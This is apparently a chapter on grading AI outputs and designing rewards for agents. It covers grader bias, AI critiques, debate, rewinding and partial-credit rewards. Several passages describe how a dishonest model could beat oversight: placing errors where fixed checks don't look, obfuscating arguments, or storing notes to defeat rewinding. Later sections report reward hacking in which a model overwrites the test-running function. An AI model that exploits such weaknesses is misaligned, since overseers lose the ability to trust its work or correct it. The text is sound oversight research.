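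*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared a grader built from o3-mini with teaching assistants in a university course on proofs. The grader often spotted a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also penalized skipped steps that the course allowed. On the last of five linked parts, it agreed with the graduate assistants about solution quality 33% of the time, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time.

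Either bias can reverse a ranking if it affects some outputs more than others. Suppose a grader scores short answers accurately but scores long ones one point too high on a ten-point scale. Systems A and B each answer 100 questions, and experts find that each system's long answers are as good as its short ones.

| System | Long answers | Experts' average | Grader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
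| B | 80 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

A is better by 0.4, but the grader puts B ahead by 0.2. The ranking reverses whenever

bias × (B's share of long answers − A's share) > A's true lead,

and here 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6, which is more than 0.4. The grader is half a point too generous on average, and subtracting half a point from every score would leave B in front. The correction has to come off the long answers only.

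Switching graders changed the ranking in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of how well AI systems modify laboratory procedures, because the new grader was more generous to some systems than to others. Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 tasks that another AI model had already graded. The two graders were within one level of each other 99.95% of the time, but Opus 5 raised average scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) by between 0.025 for GLM 5.2 and 0.106 for its own work, and two pairs of neighboring systems changed places. The large increase for its own work may be favoritism, but Opus 5 also came first under the other grader, and stronger systems tended to gain more from the change. The comparison included no human grades, so it can't show whether Opus 5 favored its own work.

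Grouping outputs by one person's marks can also make an unbiased grader look biased. The lowest group includes some outputs that the person marked too low by accident, so any second marker will look generous there and, for the opposite reason, harsh in the highest group. This effect may explain some of the radiology study's finding that most AI judges counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more. A second human's marks in the same groups show how much of this pattern to expect from an unbiased marker.

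### Separating bias from quality

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, offer a statistical model that estimates a grader's bias and the difference between two systems together. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the British government. In the simplest version, a person and an AI grader mark the same answers from systems A and B. Each mark depends on a position on a hidden scale,

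φ = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M,

where G is +1 for the AI grader and −1 for the person, and M is +1 for system A and −1 for system B. Cutpoints divide the hidden scale into marks, so that the log-odds of a mark of j or lower are c_j − φ. The model estimates the cutpoints from the data, so it doesn't have to assume that going from 3 to 4 means as much as going from 8 to 9.

The AI grader's bias relative to the person is 2β₁, and the difference between the systems is 2β₂. The model can separate them because a better answer raises both graders' marks, while leniency raises only one grader's. Further terms can show whether a grader favors one system or grades particular questions differently.

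The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which the overseer can use to decide when to stop collecting marked answers. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating the grader's coefficient as negligible if its whole range lies between −0.18 and 0.18. A shift of 0.18 on the hidden scale would raise a 50% chance of exceeding a given mark to about 54%. If the range lies entirely outside these limits, the grader has a bias worth correcting. If it crosses either limit, the overseer needs more marked answers.

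The model also helps to interpret poor agreement between graders. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero but rose substantially once each grader's overall leniency or harshness was removed. Those graders' scores needed correcting for this bias, whereas random disagreement would have called for a better grader. All the examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but aren't evidence about real graders.

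The model can only find biases that it has a term for. In the long-answer example, on the ordinary ten-point scale, a version with terms only for grader and system would average the experts' gap of 0.4 with the grader's gap of −0.2 and put A ahead by 0.1. Adding a term for how the AI grader treats long answers recovers both the true gap of 0.4 and the bias of 1. With a term for length alone, you can't tell whether graders overrate long answers or long answers are better. Even the fuller version treats the experts' marks as correct, so it would miss any bias toward long answers that the experts share.

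### Testing the decision

In tests by Pathak and colleagues, GPT-5.5 matched the official mark exactly on only 25% of question parts that deserved partial credit in the first round, and 33% in the second. Many of these errors canceled out over a whole exam paper, and the correlation between GPT-5.5's totals and the official totals was at least 0.93 in the second round.

Whether the AI's marking was good enough depended on the decision it was used for. Using its marks would have selected the same five students out of 26 for India's Olympiad team. On an earlier-stage exam with 350 candidates, it identified 31 of the top 40 but only seven of the top ten. It had identified three of the top ten before its instructions were revised. The revision was based on the same scripts, so Pathak and colleagues say the improvement needs confirming on an exam that wasn't used to write the instructions.

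Having the grader flag marks for a person to check helps, but it misses some errors. On the team-selection papers, GPT-5.5 classed 1,724 of 1,898 marks as confident and flagged none of them for review. Of those, 87 (5%) were more than a point off.

Repeated marking has a similar limit. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times per answer and accepted a grade only when enough runs agreed on it. With five categories, the strictest setting raised accuracy from 59% to 64% but left nearly half of the answers for people to mark.

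All five tests use ordinary outputs. If a model later trains on the grader's scores, its outputs will change, so the overseer has to run the tests again.

### Giving the grader a correct answer

An AI grader that fails these tests may be unable to answer the question correctly itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,200 answers to 200 questions, mostly on business and finance, and had three people judge each answer. AI judges then chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, with different reference answers to mark against. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the human verdicts.

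| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Written by an expert | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o was poor at grading answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, and giving it its own wrong answers made it worse. Giving it an expert's answer removed most of the gap. With the expert's answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, graded as well as or better than GPT-4o did without them.

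The reference answer given to a grader has to be correct. When the five judges marked single answers to questions that GPT-4o could solve, their average kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Having people verify an AI's answer therefore gives most of the benefit of having an expert write one. Skipping the check is risky, because 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that Krumdick and colleagues took from a popular benchmark had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

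Newer models can answer more questions, so they should need reference answers less often when grading. The hardest work to grade will still tend to be work the grader couldn't have done.

### AI judges on long outputs

References help much less with long reports, which rarely have one correct answer. LongJudgeBench (Chen and colleagues, June 2026) has 1,944 judging tasks from six datasets covering research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. Experts supplied the correct judgments. Eight AI judges did the tasks with no help, with a marking scheme, with reference material, or with both.

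Average accuracy across the 32 combinations of judge and help was 0.56, and only 12 exceeded 0.60. Accuracy can fall below the 0.5 expected from guessing because a judge that gives two outputs the same mark counts as wrong if the experts preferred one.

References appear to help most overall, but nearly all of that comes from one dataset, in which the judge only has to decide whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right final answer. These averages, calculated from the published results, separate it from the other datasets that have references:

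| Help given | Checking a final answer | Reports, surveys and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Marking scheme | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Reference | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Some judges also failed the order test. When two pieces of creative writing swapped places, GPT-4o mini chose the same position again 79% of the time, while Kimi K2.6 did so 11% of the time. On medical reviews, GPT-5.2 did so 56% of the time. Accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer on three of the datasets, but not on the others. The leading models released since then may do better.

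### Simple and complex graders

Adding more stages to a grader often doesn't help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, compares five ways of instructing AI graders. The simplest puts the whole marking scheme into one request. The others split the scheme into weighted criteria or separate items, have a model rewrite it, or use software to tune the instructions on artificial examples. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error as a share of the scale.

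| Work graded | One request | Scheme split up | Scheme rewritten | Instructions tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Agents ordering DNA | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The simple grader was best or nearly best on all four. Some of the complex ones may have failed completely. On the DNA task, four models with tuned instructions had the same average error, which suggests that they gave nearly every run the same mark. Splitting the scheme did help some weaker models, and it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 0.263 to 0.155.

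The report's main result, that the simple method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from a different comparison. The baseline graders there were weaker models that also received the whole scheme in one request, so the reduction is mostly due to using a better model.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with three nonexperts on the essays and three on the biology answers. The nonexperts had average errors of 0.159 on the essays and 0.187 on the biology answers, and cost over a thousand times more than GPT-4.1. After allowing for differences between individual graders, only the result for essays was statistically significant.

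Detailed marking schemes can still help, despite these results. RAND's complex graders mostly relied on software to rewrite or divide a scheme, whereas Pathak and colleagues rewrote one themselves, for a question about a quantum search algorithm. The old version gave one point for a correct diagram and two for a description, and the new one listed five specific things the student had to show. The share of marks that exactly matched the official ones rose from 15% to 45%.

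## Grading work the overseer cannot fully check

The methods so far assume that a grader can read the whole output and judge each part. The overseer often has time to read only some of it, or doesn't know enough to judge the hardest parts.

### Checking some of the claims

Suppose a report makes 40 claims, 3 of them false, and the grader has time to check 10 chosen at random. All three false claims fall among the 30 unchecked ones with probability

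(30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) = 0.41,

so the grader finds at least one with probability 0.59. Finding all of them takes far more work, and so does finding a single false claim.

| Claims checked | Finds at least one of 3 | Finds all 3 | Finds the only false claim, if there is just one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Ten clean checks are weak evidence that a report is sound, because they would still occur about 5% of the time if nine of its 40 claims were false. Small samples are more useful for judging the system that wrote the reports than for judging any one report. Ten checks on each of 100 reports are enough to estimate an error rate of 7.5% to within about two percentage points.

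Checking every claim doesn't guarantee a correct grade either, because graders make mistakes. If each verdict independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Most errors are likely to be false alarms. The grader has a 94% chance of catching all three false claims but only a 47% chance of passing all 37 true ones.

More checking can hurt good work. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyze reviews that reject an answer as soon as one check fails. Each further check makes a false answer less likely to pass, but it also makes a true one more likely to be rejected by mistake. If each check has a 2% false alarm rate, a flawless report passes 10 checks with probability 0.82 and 40 checks with probability 0.45. An overseer who uses this rule should have someone recheck a failed claim before rejecting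 the report.

### Sampling at random or by risk

When a grader checks claims at random, the model can't predict which ones the grader will choose. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organizer checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, however persuasively the model defends it. A fixed rule for choosing claims gives no such guarantee, and a model in training may learn to make its mistakes in claims the rule doesn't select. Random sampling is also the simplest way to estimate an overall error rate.

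Sampling by risk makes sense when a few claims could do most of the harm, like the dose in a veterinary answer, or when something easy to measure predicts where the errors are. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) scored each answer by how improbable its wording was under a second model. On multiple-choice exam questions, a wrong answer got a higher score than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the answering model's own uncertainty. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the answers were short, so the signal may work differently on reports.

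A grader can easily combine the two methods. With time for 10 checks, the grader could use four on the riskiest claims and six on claims chosen at random from the other 36. If one of the three false claims is among the risky four, the grader will check it. If none is, the chance of finding a false claim is 0.43, compared with 0.59 if all 10 checks were random. The grader can use only the six random checks to estimate the error rate of the remaining claims.

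### Help from AI critiques

A grader can also have an AI model list possible faults, which the grader then checks. This is often easier than searching from scratch, though the list may leave out real faults and include invented ones.

In an early test at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people look for flaws in summaries of long passages, with or without eight critiques written by a model. With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Human writers had planted a flaw in some summaries to mislead readers, and people found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without.

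The people who wrote these misleading summaries also judged whether each reported flaw was real. They accepted 71% of the flaws that people reported with help from critiques and 73% of those reported without it, so the critiques hardly changed precision. But people reported more flaws with critiques. The figures imply that the number of real flaws reported per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of false ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. A grader who uses critiques and deducts points for every reported flaw would therefore deduct more points for flaws that don't exist.

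In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize code. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors from the same pool spent around 50 minutes reviewing each piece. The critic caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial objections. Reviewers who started from its critique caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than unaided reviewers did.

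McAleese and colleagues could make the critic more thorough or more accurate, but not both at once. They had it write several critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

quality score + b × (number of passages criticized),

where a separate model predicts the quality score. A larger b favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more false claims. They didn't know which setting would be best for training a model. An overseer screening for dangerous errors would probably choose a large b and have people confirm each fault.

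Critiques can also show which work to reread. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. Second reviewers without critiques found serious problems in only 6% of such "flawless" answers. Part of the difference may come from reviewers believing the critic, since only one group saw its critiques.

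### When people start from the AI's marks

Translation researchers have tested a more direct form of help, in which the AI marks the errors first and a person corrects the marks. This might save time, but people may also accept marks they would not have made themselves.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave professional translators English-to-German translations on which a GPT-4 system had already marked possible errors. The translators could remove, change or add marks before giving each segment (about a sentence) a score. Their final markings averaged 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 for people working without help, and they spent 31 seconds per error instead of 71.

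These figures overstate how much the AI helped. It had already marked 1.5 errors per segment, so most of the increase came from its own marks. Time per segment fell only from 58 seconds to 52. Skipping the 24% of segments in which the AI had found no errors could save more time, and would have reversed the order of only one pair of translation systems. This works for ranking systems but would be riskier for accepting individual translations, because people marked at least one error in about one in nine of those segments.

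In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators revised error marks made by an AI system, by a colleague or by themselves. Revising the AI's marks took 12% less time than marking errors from scratch for Chinese-to-English and 2% less for English-to-German. In nearly every comparison, revising the AI's marks also brought the translators' marks closer to a reference set that human annotators had made and then revised.

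Here, too, the AI's help doesn't seem to have led people to find many more errors than they would have alone. People starting from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems. Those who started from the AI's marks deleted about a quarter of them and added about twice as many new ones as the AI had marked, ending with 2.5 to 2.8 times the AI's count. Revising their own marks helped more clearly. Translators who did this ended with 19% more errors marked for Chinese-to-English and 31% more for English-to-German, so a second look may be worth paying for even without an AI.

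Riley and colleagues also tested whether people defer to existing marks. They added false "major" errors where none of three earlier annotators had found anything wrong. Translators left 13% of these unchanged for Chinese-to-English and 25% for English-to-German, and one translator left 79%. Under the usual weights, each major error counts 5 points against the translation. The false errors were mixed in with a human annotator's real ones, and the translators didn't know who had made the marks, so the test measured deference to existing marks in general.

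Zouhar and colleagues tested the opposite mistake by garbling part of a translation and leaving the garbled words unmarked. Translators with AI help marked the garbled words 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without it. Yet they scored the garbled version below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those without help. The missing marks don't seem to have made translators careless, but the help didn't improve the scores they gave on this test.

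Assisted graders can also take on the AI's preferences. The GPT-4 system and the people who corrected its marks both gave first place to a translation system built on GPT-4, which Zouhar and colleagues treat as a sign of bias. They recommend using different models to translate and to mark errors. An overseer can plant a few false marks in ordinary work and stop relying on annotators who keep too many of them. The overseer could also have people mark the text before they see the AI's suggestions, but neither study tried this.

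### Debate over a disputed step

A critique leaves the grader to decide whether the critic or the author is right. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, lets the author reply. The two sides then narrow their disagreement until a judge can settle it. In the sales run, a critic might object that step 3 uses the wrong year's exchange rates. The agent replies that it used the year given in the data file, and the critic points to a line in the file's header that gives a different year. The judge then has to read only that line, however long the run is.

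*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker model grade a stronger one. A "proposer" model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why, and the two sides then exchanged further arguments. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued alone. The judge's score is F1, averaged over "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts.

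| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
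| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two results are not statistically significant, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate worked, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many of the right ones as before. This helps in training, where approving a wrong answer rewards the model for faulty work.

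Elasky and colleagues think debate works only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held for the three successful pairs and neither held for the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule.

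The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the gain. Removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs, so one independent critique can replace the debate with less computation. The judges in those pairs also ended within three points of the critic's own score, which suggests that they learned what the critic knew but gained little beyond that from the debate. An overseer who trusted the critic could almost have used its verdict directly. A critic that might mislead is a harder case, and here every critic was free to argue for what it believed.

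### Arguments that nobody can fault

Debate depends on the critic finding the faulty step, but some arguments are wrong in a place that nobody can identify. For example, if a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two primes, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing either factor. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can split the claim into two parts, that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none between X and its square root. One of these must be false. But a critic who could tell which one, whatever X is, could factor the number, and that can be infeasible.

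The obfuscated-arguments problem arises when an honest critic can say only that an argument contains a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Random checks don't help much, because checking ten steps of a 100-step argument with one bad step finds it only 10% of the time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

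Their solution puts the burden on the side making the argument:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

In the example, the estimator can give each half of the argument a probability of about 0.5. The prover can't factor the number either, so it can't reliably show that one of these figures is wrong. The original claim therefore fails without the estimator having to find the mistake.

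Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can win too, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. An argument with 40 independent steps that must all hold has a 96% chance of holding if each step is 99.9% likely to be right, but only a 45% chance if each is 98% likely. Few people can judge a step precisely enough to tell 98% from 99.9%.

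The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so a valid proof could be rejected unless the prover finds a more stable version. A programmer could meet the stability requirement by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the verdict on the code doesn't depend on any single test. The results are purely theoretical, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability after an error in the main theorem.

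### Rewinding the model

Debate normally assumes that at least one of the two models argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for some tasks by having the overseer rewind the model, which isn't possible with a person. The overseer saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

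Rewinding the model to the same saved state before each question matters when the full record of a computation is too long to read. If the overseer asked about one entry after another without rewinding, a dishonest model could invent each answer to fit the earlier questions. With rewinding, the model has to answer as if it had written out the record in advance. The overseer compares a few randomly chosen entries with a trusted source, such as a human judgment or a database, and a separate procedure tests whether the record leads to the claimed result.

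The method works only if the result is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the entries wouldn't change it. If errors in up to 5% of the entries can't change the result, any record that leads to a wrong result has errors in more than 5% of them. Checking 59 entries at random will then find at least one error with a probability of at least 0.95. The number of checks is the same for a thousand entries as for a million.

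In a test with a classifier of handwritten digits as the trusted source, the overseer typically needed about 76 queries, even for a computation that used 67 million. That test needed no human judgment, and most long reports are not robust in this sense, since a single wrong exchange rate in the sales run is enough to spoil the recommendation. The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes somewhere the overseer doesn't rewind, which is easy for an agent with access to files or the internet.

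### Judgments that remain, and errors that go together

Splitting a hard task into parts helps only if someone can judge each one. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that no one will be able to judge the parts of some research in which AI agents study whether the next generation of AI is safe. Part of that research is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a larger one. Experts may disagree about the answer or share the same wrong intuition. Training can make this worse, because agents rewarded for human approval will tend to keep the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

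Most oversight methods assume that a person can judge each part of the work correctly. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that casts doubt on this. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting the work is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether that holds for safety research is an open question.

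They also argue that even good judgments are hard to combine when their errors are correlated. Suppose ten papers each find that a new model is safe. If each had an independent 20% chance of missing a real problem, all ten would miss it about once in ten million cases. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that they all miss the problem is at least about 5%. Errors can be correlated when agents share training data, reviewers share biases or studies share methods. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure these correlations, so their strength in practice remains unknown.

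Correlation also changes the earlier 0.45 probability of getting all 40 verdicts right. Suppose 5% of reports contain something that misleads the grader throughout, such as an unreliable source that looks trustworthy. The grader judges 70% of the claims correctly in those reports and 99.47% in the others, so average accuracy is still 98%.

| How the grader's errors arise | All 40 verdicts right | Ten or more wrong |
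|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.45 | 1 report in about 200 million |
| Mostly in the 5% of misleading reports | 0.77 | 1 report in 25 |
| All together or not at all | 0.98 | 1 report in 50 |

Correlated mistakes are concentrated in fewer reports, which makes a perfect set of verdicts more likely but also makes sets with many mistakes common. All three graders would score 98% on a test that measures only average accuracy.

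A second grader can correct the first only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each is 98% accurate, their errors are independent, and an expert correctly settles every disagreement. A wrong verdict survives only if both graders make the same mistake, so the probability that all 40 verdicts are right is 0.98. If the second grader repeats every mistake of the first, the expert never sees a disagreement and the probability stays at 0.45. Running the same model twice may repeat most of its mistakes, so a second grader that uses another model family, other sources or another method is likely to help more.

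## Rewarding agents for partly finished tasks

A grader's repeated mistakes do the most damage in training, because an agent can learn to exploit them. The developer's method for turning a partly finished task into an outcome reward (a training signal based only on the result of a run) therefore matters a lot.

### Turning a partial result into one number

The simplest outcome reward is the share of automatic tests that the result passes. An agent that passes 12 of 20 tests gets 0.6, whichever 12 they are. If some outcomes matter more than others, the designer can list the outcomes as checkpoints and assign points to each.

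TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark in which agents do office work at a simulated software company, also pays a bonus for finishing:

S = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. With ten points available, nine of them give a score of 0.45 and all ten give 1. The last point is worth 0.55 and each of the others 0.05.

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. It arranges the requirements for each paper as a tree, and a grader passes or fails each of the smallest ones. Each larger requirement, up to the whole paper, gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, with no bonus for completion. If a replication has two parts with weights 3 and 1, an agent that meets one of two equally weighted requirements in the first part and everything in the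 second scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4, or 0.625.

Some current benchmarks give credit for partly finished tasks, and others don't. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a model of the same name that Tencent trained to work in a Linux terminal. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which counts only fully solved tasks, T1 scored 64.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.5%. On Long-Horizon Terminal Bench, which gives partial credit on 46 longer tasks, Claude scored 37.3 and T1 scored 27.9. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the reversal can't be attributed to partial credit alone.

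### How runs compete within a group

In group relative policy optimization, described earlier, a run i with reward rᵢ has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and runs with a negative one less likely. These are the advantages for some groups of four runs:

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | none |
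| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 1.7 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | −1.4, 0, 0, 1.4 |
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.51, 0.52 | −1.4, 0, 0, 1.4 |

If an agent solves a task 5% of the time and its attempts are grouped in fours, all four attempts fail in 81% of groups. With an all-or-nothing reward, they all score zero and the agent learns nothing from them. Partial credit can make some of those groups useful.

However, the last two rows have the same advantages. A run that gets 0.52 instead of 0.50 is reinforced as strongly as one that gets 0.6 instead of 0.2. If an AI grader set those scores, a difference of 0.02 could easily be noise. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages in the last row would be 20 times smaller than those in the row above.

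### T1's reward for each passed test

Yang and colleagues gave T1 partial credit because it rarely solved the hard training tasks completely. If a run passes P tests, its reward is

r = P / 20.

The reward depends on the number of tests passed rather than the share, because harder tasks were designed to have more tests. Passing 10 of 20 tests earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1, although both runs pass half their tests. There is also no bonus for completing a task, so a perfect result on a task with four tests, the median number, earns 0.2, which is less than the reward for passing half the tests on a 20-test task.

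A second model, called a critic, predicts the reward each run will get, and T1 learns from the difference between the prediction and the result. An easy task therefore isn't at a disadvantage for having a low maximum reward. The last test on any task still counts no more than the others.

With this reward, T1 improved from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. An earlier model trained with an all-or-nothing reward improved from 43.8% to 47.2%, but it started from a weaker checkpoint and trained on different tasks with an untrained critic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparison that isolates the reward's effect.

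Partial credit also didn't fix group-relative training in their experiments. With the same reward, the model trained this way solved 46 of the 89 benchmark tasks after 10 steps and 46 again after 20. The critic-based run had solved about 50 after 10 steps. The difference is small, and they scored the group-relative version only twice, but its training reward showed no upward trend either.

Rewarding an agent for each test it passes encourages it to keep working to pass one more. In experiments with a smaller model, the number of turns (rounds of issuing commands and reading the output) grew out of control, and adding a length penalty didn't stop the growth. In the main run, turns per task rose from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off, while the benchmark score continued to rise, so at least some of the extra work was useful.

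The finished model still works for a long time on tasks it can't solve. It averaged 94 turns on the benchmark, up from 31.5 before this training. On six unsolved tasks that Yang and colleagues examined, it took 164 to 473 turns and ran out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 6 to 40. The two models had different limits on input and output length, which may explain part of the gap.

### Per-test and all-or-nothing rewards compared

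Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran a more controlled comparison than T1. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems and left a loophole by letting answers replace the function that runs the tests. One reward gave credit only for passing every test, and the other gave credit in proportion to the tests passed. They repeated each experiment ten times, each time with the training data in a different order.

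Reward hacking took over slightly later with per-test rewards, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The models discovered the loophole about as early as they did without per-test rewards, but hacking then spread more slowly. By the end, the rates of hacking were nearly the same, and per-test rewards seem to have helped the models only slightly in solving problems honestly.

Wong and colleagues attribute the delay to the higher average reward in each group. Suppose three honest attempts fail and a fourth run cheats. With all-or-nothing scoring, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the cheating run has an advantage of 1.7. If the honest attempts earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the tests they pass, the cheating run's advantage falls to 1.2. It still scores highest, so training still favours it. Wong and colleagues also found that adding easier problems reduced hacking, which fits this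 explanation because honest attempts then succeed more often.

In two training runs, per-test rewards had the side effect of making answers suddenly grow until they hit the length limit. Wong and colleagues suggest that partial credit can give a decent answer a lower advantage than a nonsense one. An answer that scores 0.7 has an advantage of −1.7 if the other three answers in its group score 1. A nonsense answer that scores 0 has an advantage of −1.4 if the others in its group score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so training on both groups discourages the decent answer more.

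### Half credit for graded criteria

Many results have no tests that a grader could count as passed or failed, so the grader has to judge them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using a separate list of criteria for each question. If a criterion concerns something like a number or a time, an AI model extracts the value from the answer and a program checks it. For other criteria, an AI judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

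The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, except that an answer gets zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Suppose two essential criteria have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and an optional one has a weight of 0.2. An answer that half meets the second essential criterion and fully meets the other two criteria gets 0.85. An answer that half meets both essential criteria and fully meets the optional one has a weighted sum of 0.6, but gets zero.

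Limiting each criterion to three levels of credit helps in group-relative training. The judge can't score two answers 0.02 apart on a criterion, so the algorithm can't magnify a difference that trivial. The judge can still mistakenly give 0.5 to an answer that deserves 1.

The programs that check values can produce nearly identical scores, so Yu and colleagues spread the scores out. In a task of reading text from an image, an answer with one typing error and an answer with ten might both score above 0.9, and the difference would have almost no effect next to a criterion whose scores run from 0 to 1. If the threshold for an acceptable score is 0.5, scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. When every answer in a group falls below the threshold, none can score above 0.5 after the adjustment, so the best of several failures never gets full credit. Spreading scores out makes sense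 for counted typing errors, which are real differences, but doing it to a judge's fine-grained marks would also magnify the noise in them.

On 15 tests, the original model averaged 73.5. Training with ordinary rewards for correct final answers raised the average to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training data, and the graded criteria added another 0.8 to 1.7 points. Yu and colleagues didn't test half credit separately, so how much it contributed to that gain is unknown. They also picked the best saved version of each model by its average on the same 15 tests, which probably slightly inflates the scores of all the trained models.

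### Easy checkpoints and missing endings

A checkpoint that every run passes does no harm in group-relative training, because it adds the same amount to each score and subtracting the mean removes it. Easy checkpoints matter when the agent passes them only some of the time, because they can then outweigh the hard ones.

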